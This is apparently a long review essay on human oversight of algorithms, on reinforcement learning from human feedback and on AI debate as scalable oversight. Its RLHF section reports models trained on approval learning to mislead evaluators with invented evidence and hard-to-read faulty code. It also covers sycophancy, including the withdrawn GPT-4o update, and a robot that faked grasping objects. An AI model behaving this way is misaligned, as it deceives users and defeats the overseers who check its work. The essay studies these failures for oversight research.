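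The third row is the most relevant to oversight because it compares a system checked by a person with the same system unchecked. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made results worse. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, oversight raises accuracy most on tasks that people already do better than the AI, which there is the least reason to automate.

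The average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace, since the results varied far more than chance would explain. Publication bias probably does not account for the loss, because journals would be more likely to favour studies in which the combination succeeded. But the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and researchers chose which tasks to study.

Another limitation of the meta-analysis is that average accuracy usually counts every error equally, while oversight is meant to stop rare, serious ones. The overseer in the invented example raised the number of errors from 50 to 58. But if each uncorrected machine error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the same overseer reduces total harm by about half, from 500 units to 238. Researchers who measured only accuracy would have counted this as a failure.

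The law can also change the relevant baseline. If a court may not let an algorithm sentence anyone, the realistic alternative to a judge with an algorithm is a judge alone, and the second row of the table shows better results for the combination. This supports giving judges better information, but it does not establish that they catch the algorithm's mistakes, since they could do better on average by following a system that is usually right.

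### What happens when the machine is wrong

Researchers can only find out whether overseers catch errors by looking at cases where the machine was wrong. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

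*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

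Doctors reading heart recordings did better. In a study that *Black Box Warning* summarises, they accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. But 10% of cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. The treatment figure is closer to outcome evidence than anything in the mammogram experiment, because it records what happened to patients.

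In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament with and without AI. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with it, which is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses. The same research team also published *A Deep Learning Model Enhances Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy to More Than 96%* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), on the same injury. If the clinicians in the automation bias study were equally accurate, the bias would have caused errors in fewer than 2% of their diagnoses, and the AI could still have prevented more errors than it caused. The study is evidence that overseers follow wrong advice, but it does not by itself justify removing the AI.

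All these experiments need enough machine errors to study, so they often include far more than a working system would make. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false finding by the AI. Overseers who see an error once in several hundred cases may be less alert than volunteers in an experiment, in which case the experiments overstate how well oversight works. But doctors responsible for real patients might take more care than volunteers, and the experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

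### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. People often find decisions by algorithms dehumanising, and a rigid rule cannot respond to circumstances its designers did not foresee. Someone who is refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their case and answer for the decision. This reason for oversight does not depend on the person being more accurate than the machine, so accuracy data cannot refute it.

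Oversight may not deliver accountability, and it can even weaken it. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The officers did investigate badly, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department and its suppliers had decided to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

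Respect for people's dignity is a good reason to give them a reviewer who can listen to them and change the decision. It doesn't support the claim that the reviewer will catch the system's errors, so an agency that relies on the dignity argument should not also count the reviewer as a safety measure. The agency can also measure parts of dignity by recording how many people request a review, how long they wait and how often the reviewer changes the outcome.

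### Better training and better design

Another reply is that existing oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and that better training or design would fix it. According to the research Green reviews, training reduces some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and neither do explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Practice may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

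Explanations have mostly helped little. In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased imaging models, and the clinicians' accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

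Changing the order of work looks more promising. In some designs, people are prompted to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so they can compare the two. Green cites two experiments in which such prompts improved results. *Check the box!*, a hiring experiment, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output, which gives designers a specific behaviour to encourage. The meta-analysis included three experiments that divided a task in advance between person and machine. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, a range compatible with a substantial loss or a large gain.

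Designers can also hide advice that is likely to mislead. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated this approach. Hiding poor predictions improved joint performance when the person performed better than the AI, but showing all predictions was preferable when the AI performed better. The simulation relied on assumptions about how often clinicians would accept the AI's recommendations, so it cannot show how real clinicians would respond when advice is hidden.

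Experiments thus give some support to the claim that design can improve oversight, but much less to the claim that it makes oversight reliable. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed earlier reviews and found that they generally proposed remedies for over-reliance without assessing how well they worked, although some individual experiments had tested them.

Some of the difficulty may come from asking one person to check each output as it appears. Gaube and colleagues also describe overseers who study a system's results over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. Someone comparing thousands of decisions could notice that a system treats one group unfairly, which may not be visible in any single case. The Gaube framework is a proposal and does not show that such oversight reduces harm, but it defines oversight as effective if it makes harms less likely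 or less severe, which outcome evidence could test.

### Who should have to prove that oversight works

Green wants everyone to treat human oversight as ineffective until the agency that proposes it shows otherwise. At present, critics have to show that a safeguard fails, usually after the system is in use and without access to the agency's data. Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone or to ban them altogether.

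Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. He would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the system became. For other uses, the role of people would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision requires. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision requires a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is reliable and the decision follows fixed rules, the algorithm can largely make the decision, and too much human involvement could make the result worse. In mixed cases people should decide, with help from the algorithm only if tests show a benefit.

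The agency would then have to test the person and the algorithm together. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also have to publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. If the system went into use, the agency would monitor overrides for problems such as racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

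Putting the burden on the agency makes sense because the agency chooses the system, controls the data and can refuse to buy. But an agency that waits for proof may keep making errors that the algorithm would have prevented, since people with AI did considerably better than people alone in the meta-analysis. Small agencies may also lack the staff to run experiments. Laboratory tests are only a proxy for daily work, and can fail to reproduce its boredom and time pressure.

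An agency could do some of this testing with little effort by planting 100 known errors among routine test cases and counting how many its officials catch. If they caught 60, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 50% to 70%, precise enough to tell a useful check from a nominal one. The agency could also count wrongful overrides in the same exercise, then judge whether oversight prevents enough errors to justify those it adds. The Parliament Magazine article, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, went further and called for the EU to require randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems reach the market, but Article 14 does not require such trials.

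## Training AI models on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a model. Evaluators compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give more answers of the kind the evaluators prefer. The method depends on evaluators being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which people who oversee automated systems already in use often cannot do.

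### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Such a model can continue a text well without being useful. When researchers asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for a story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced more writing assignments instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

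OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst.

OpenAI then used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r, the reward. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is assumed to be the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

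P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

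In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point. For each answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average:

r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the model gave answer y before this step, p(y) is the probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start giving strange answers that the reward model scores too highly because nobody ranked anything like them. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is small, a slight difference in reward can therefore cause a large difference in behaviour.

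### From a simulated backflip to commercial chatbots

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed their version of the method partly for safety reasons. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write a good reward formula for a task such as cleaning a table. A formula that only roughly captures the goal can reward behaviour that nobody wants. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify or demonstrate, so the researchers built the reward from people's comparisons of behaviour.

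OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task, but it produced a less elegant flip.

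The researchers also found that a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. They fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. It was therefore public knowledge from the start that a model could satisfy its evaluators without doing the task.

Researchers next applied the method to language, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022, OpenAI extended it with InstructGPT to the full range of requests its customers submitted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described similar training at Anthropic, which updated its models every week with new human feedback.

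### What the early evidence covered

Supporters of preference training can make two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the training changes behaviour, making models more helpful and more willing to refuse harmful requests. The second is that it gives models the values their developers intend, so that the models will also behave well in situations nobody has checked.

The evidence for helpfulness was direct and strong. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Evaluators who had not supplied any training data had similar preferences. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT made up information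 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the main measure was the evaluators' preference, which the training was meant to raise, so it could not reveal errors that evaluators tend to miss.

Studies disagree on whether training on human preferences makes models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used a multiple-choice version of the test on other models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 25% after the full training, although most of the fall came from the supervised step. The effect may therefore depend on how developers train the model and how testers measure truthfulness.

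InstructGPT did not support the claim about refusals. OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness first during training, and the resulting models usually followed harmful instructions. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A developer who wants refusals has to train for them, as Bai and colleagues did by aiming for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Testers can then count how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), its public account of how it tested the two models, describes needless refusals as very rare.

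It is hard to test whether a model has the intended values. A model that shares its evaluators' values and one that produces whatever they approve of will give the same answers wherever the evaluators judge well. They differ only where evaluators are mistaken or absent, and the rankings contain no information about what people would want there. The claim that training on preferences gives a model the intended values therefore rested on an argument that the reward model would learn why people prefer an answer, and that the trained model would apply those reasons in new situations.

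Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts.

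### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when evaluators make mistakes, using two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

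Wen and colleagues trained two models for QuALITY. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The table compares each model before and after preference training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

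| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate | All evaluation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Each question had two options, so someone guessing at random would accept a wrong answer half the time. After the training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than that on these questions.

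The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

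The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward only imitated human judgement, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. The task-specific reward for QuALITY came from people who worked without a time limit, so hurried training data cannot explain the QuALITY result.

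In these experiments, training on approval made approval a worse guide to correctness. The heart-rhythm drugs also improved a proxy without improving the outcome, but they did not make heart monitors less accurate. Developers who check a model by reading some of its answers can be misled in the same way as the evaluators. A detector that was almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws in programs did little better than chance on flaws that arose from this training.

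### Sycophancy and its sources

Language models often agree with or flatter users when they should correct them, a fault known as sycophancy. Preference training is a plausible cause, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined preference data that Anthropic had used for training and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so training on the data could both encourage and discourage sycophancy.

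A larger analysis from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker effect. It used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. When comparing pairs of answers, people preferred the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

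Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That describes the data fairly, but training can amplify a weak preference. In the Anthropic data, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the pairs that were not tied. A reward model that learned only this preference would score agreeable answers about 0.35 higher. If an agreeable and a critical answer start out equally likely, then by the formula above the trained model would give the agreeable answer 59% of the time if β is 1, but 97% of the time if β is 0.1. These values of β are invented, and a real reward model also learns to favour other qualities, including truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification and proposes a change to training that stops a model's agreement with users from rising.

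Some sycophancy begins before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from before any fine-tuning to final release. They added a wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the model's answer. Before fine-tuning, every model already deferred to such suggestions, and did so more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

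Yao and colleagues also found that every fine-tuned version abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". This was true even of versions that had only had supervised training, so preference training cannot be the sole cause. However, they tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used only multiple-choice questions, and other researchers have found that this tendency grows mainly during preference training.

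The origin of sycophancy matters for fixing it, but less for judging whether preference training gives models the intended values. Developers do not intend their models to drop a correct answer because a user expresses doubt without giving a reason, so training that gave models the intended values should have removed sycophancy even if it added none.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

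In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report a test of each change's contribution.

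Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on real users) seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it chose to release it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

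The testers had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, so their warning is easier to interpret in hindsight. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its pre-release tests did not include one for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while sycophancy can harm users with no malicious intent.

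The A/B test provided less independent evidence than it seemed to. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had used as a reward. If users reward flattery, a model that flatters more will do better both in training and in the test meant to check it. The expert testers used a different standard, OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

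After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good. The episode shows that preference data can push a widely used product in an unwanted direction and that ordinary checks can miss the problem. OpenAI's account covers the model's behaviour but not its effects on users, so it doesn't establish how many people were harmed.

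### What developers report about newer models

Current training no longer relies on human preferences alone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists rewards for correct answers, safety and compliance with its written specification, as well as for what users like. Anthropic says it rewards its Claude models using both human preference data and data generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. Findings about models trained only on approval, such as those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, are therefore less certain to apply to these systems. The extra rewards also make it harder to tell how much of a model's good behaviour comes from human feedback.

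Developers now look for sycophancy more systematically. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes it in the pre-release alignment checks. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that the later model did well on sycophancy and on handling users' delusions in Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. Petri scores each kind of bad behaviour from 1 to 10 on frequency and severity combined, so the score alone doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

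Other faults have not declined steadily. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models' responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the models' instructions on its own website while it worked on a correction in training. Those instructions may not protect people who use the models through other companies' products.

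In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The estimate covers the models as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training. But it means that one of the companies with the most experience of such training does not treat good behaviour in ordinary conversations as proof of good behaviour elsewhere.

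Sycophancy has probably decreased in at least some models since the GPT-4o update, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that built them. It also persists in forms that better preference data would not remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models when a profile of the user appeared directly before the question.

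None of these results shows whether the gap between approval and correctness has closed. Researchers could find out by repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with current models, using problems hard enough that the models make mistakes. The gap could have widened, since evaluators find it harder to spot mistakes in work that exceeds their own ability.

### The case for the method

Developers can correct faults in preference training, but only those they notice. OpenAI identified a likely cause of the GPT-4o fault within days and restored the old version. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data, so that models are not rewarded for agreeing when correction is needed. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness as the reward shows that a better reward can produce a better model. GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious enough for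 users and staff to recognise within a weekend, but a subtle error in a long argument might go unnoticed for much longer. Proposals to help human judges, such as debate between AI models, address this problem.

The method also beat the alternatives available at the time, though mainly on what people preferred to read. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to models trained only on example answers and, by a wide margin, to versions of GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks. On toxicity, one measure of safety, human raters gave the best scores to the model trained only on example answers. However, evaluators liked that model's answers least, and it may have scored well by writing very short or broken ones.

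The researchers who developed preference training never claimed it was enough by itself. OpenAI called it a step towards safe AI systems in 2017 and showed the robot hand that fooled its evaluators. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". These disclosures answer the charge that they oversold the method. But a method that needs other safeguards depends on the company having them, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no test for a fault that its researchers had been discussing.

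### Adoption for safety and for sales

Preference training was adopted only partly on theory. Developers had direct evidence that it produced models people preferred, which was reason enough for even a company that cared only about sales to use it. It also needed little computing power, with the main training run for the largest InstructGPT model taking less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more work on aligning existing models was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

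Companies' continued use of preference training is weak evidence that it makes models safe, because a chatbot company would still have a product that customers like even if it learned that the training does nothing for a model's values. Doctors, by contrast, had little reason to keep giving heart-rhythm drugs to patients without symptoms once the trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Because preference training also makes chatbots more appealing to customers, doubts about its effect on safety are not enough to show that companies should abandon it.

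Only the inference from pleasing answers to good values rests on theory rather than outcome evidence. A model's popularity cannot support this inference, because the training directly increases popularity. Better evidence would come from tasks where evaluators could not tell right answers from wrong ones at the time but experts later established the truth. If preference-trained models made fewer serious errors on such tasks than models trained only on example answers, that would support the claim that preference training does more than make answers look better to evaluators.

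## Debate between AI models as a way to supervise them

Preference training fails when evaluators cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the evaluator by adding a second model, which wins the debate by exposing the first model's mistakes. Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

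Two equally capable models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both models to win this zero-sum game. After training, users would get an answer without having to read a debate. In the original proposal, the models choose their own positions and may defend the same answer. Most later experiments assigned one debater the wrong answer so that researchers could measure how often it fooled the judge.

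The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### From a long question to a single check

A small version of one of the paper's examples shows how this could work. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, one of the debaters, says seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all sixteen.

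Alice must first divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob, the other debater, disputes the second half, which contains only two. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second claim. She divides those two primes into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second claim again, so Alice has to say whether 15 or 16 is prime. She picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

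If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, however she divides the total. The judge only had to check a few sums and one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues state their general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They consider a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in a class called P. With a single adviser, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find, as with a school timetable without clashes. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems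 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and playing a board game of limited length perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

If H(q, …) means that the judge accepts a claim about question q after hearing certain statements, the difference between the two arrangements is:

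- one adviser: there is an x such that H(q, x)
- debate: there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

An adviser needs only one statement that convinces the judge, while a debater needs one that survives every possible reply.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because it describes an idealised game. Its judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, whereas people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Its debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Real models would have to approach this through training, which could go in circles. Once both models became honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and one of them could start winning by lying again. The debaters must also be evenly matched, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

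The dispute also has to break down into steps that the judge can check. A dispute over how many primes lie in a range does, because the range can be split into parts and the counts for each part added up. A medical or moral judgement often combines many pieces of weak evidence, and there may be no agreed rule for combining them.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters each claimed the image showed a particular digit, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to a small neural network that acted as judge. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false digit at the start.

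The debaters in this experiment could see the whole image and the judge could not, but they did not reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues chose this design because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks, which made it hard to test debaters who could outthink a human judge. Many later experiments also hid information from the judge, and this strongly affects their results.

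### Human debaters

Early tests in ordinary language used people as debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Each argument came with up to three extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story if they wished and choose between two answers. They did better when they saw the extracts, but adding the arguments did not clearly help them further.

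The result might have arisen because the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% with the extracts alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies, the baseline already included the evidence the writers had picked out, so debate had to improve on good evidence rather than an uninformed guess.

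In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw none of the story except short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. They could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. For comparison, some sessions, called consultancies, used a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

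The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers had been collecting debates for about four months before they introduced consultancy. But the judges' mistakes suggest a plausible reason for the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended with the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

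The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose false claims.

### Model debaters and the choice of baseline

Stronger models produced a much better result a few months later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and again hid them from the judges. The best debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Software marked which quotations came from the story.

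| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% (from an earlier study) |

Model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, which supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

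Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with no help, but by only 10 compared with a single adviser. Part of the 28-point gain comes from the quotations, since accurate quotations from anyone can help a judge who has not seen the story. The single adviser is a better baseline because it can quote the story too. But it argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and an ordinary AI assistant would usually be right more often than that, so this baseline is also easy to beat.

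Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge has all the information, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge saw the same question and differed only in ability. Debate beat a single AI adviser on all nine tasks. It also beat the judge's own direct answers when the article was hidden, but had little or no advantage over them when no information was hidden.

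The researchers acknowledged that the single adviser was probably a weak baseline. They wrote that the evidence for debate would be strong if it clearly beat direct answers, or even matched a judge who had read the article, but that it did neither. They remained optimistic, partly because they had not trained the models to debate and partly because developers train models far more to answer questions directly than to judge arguments.

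They also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to the original proposal. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. With debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones. Rejecting wrong choices may matter more than average accuracy when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train the model, because accepting the model's mistakes trains it to repeat them.

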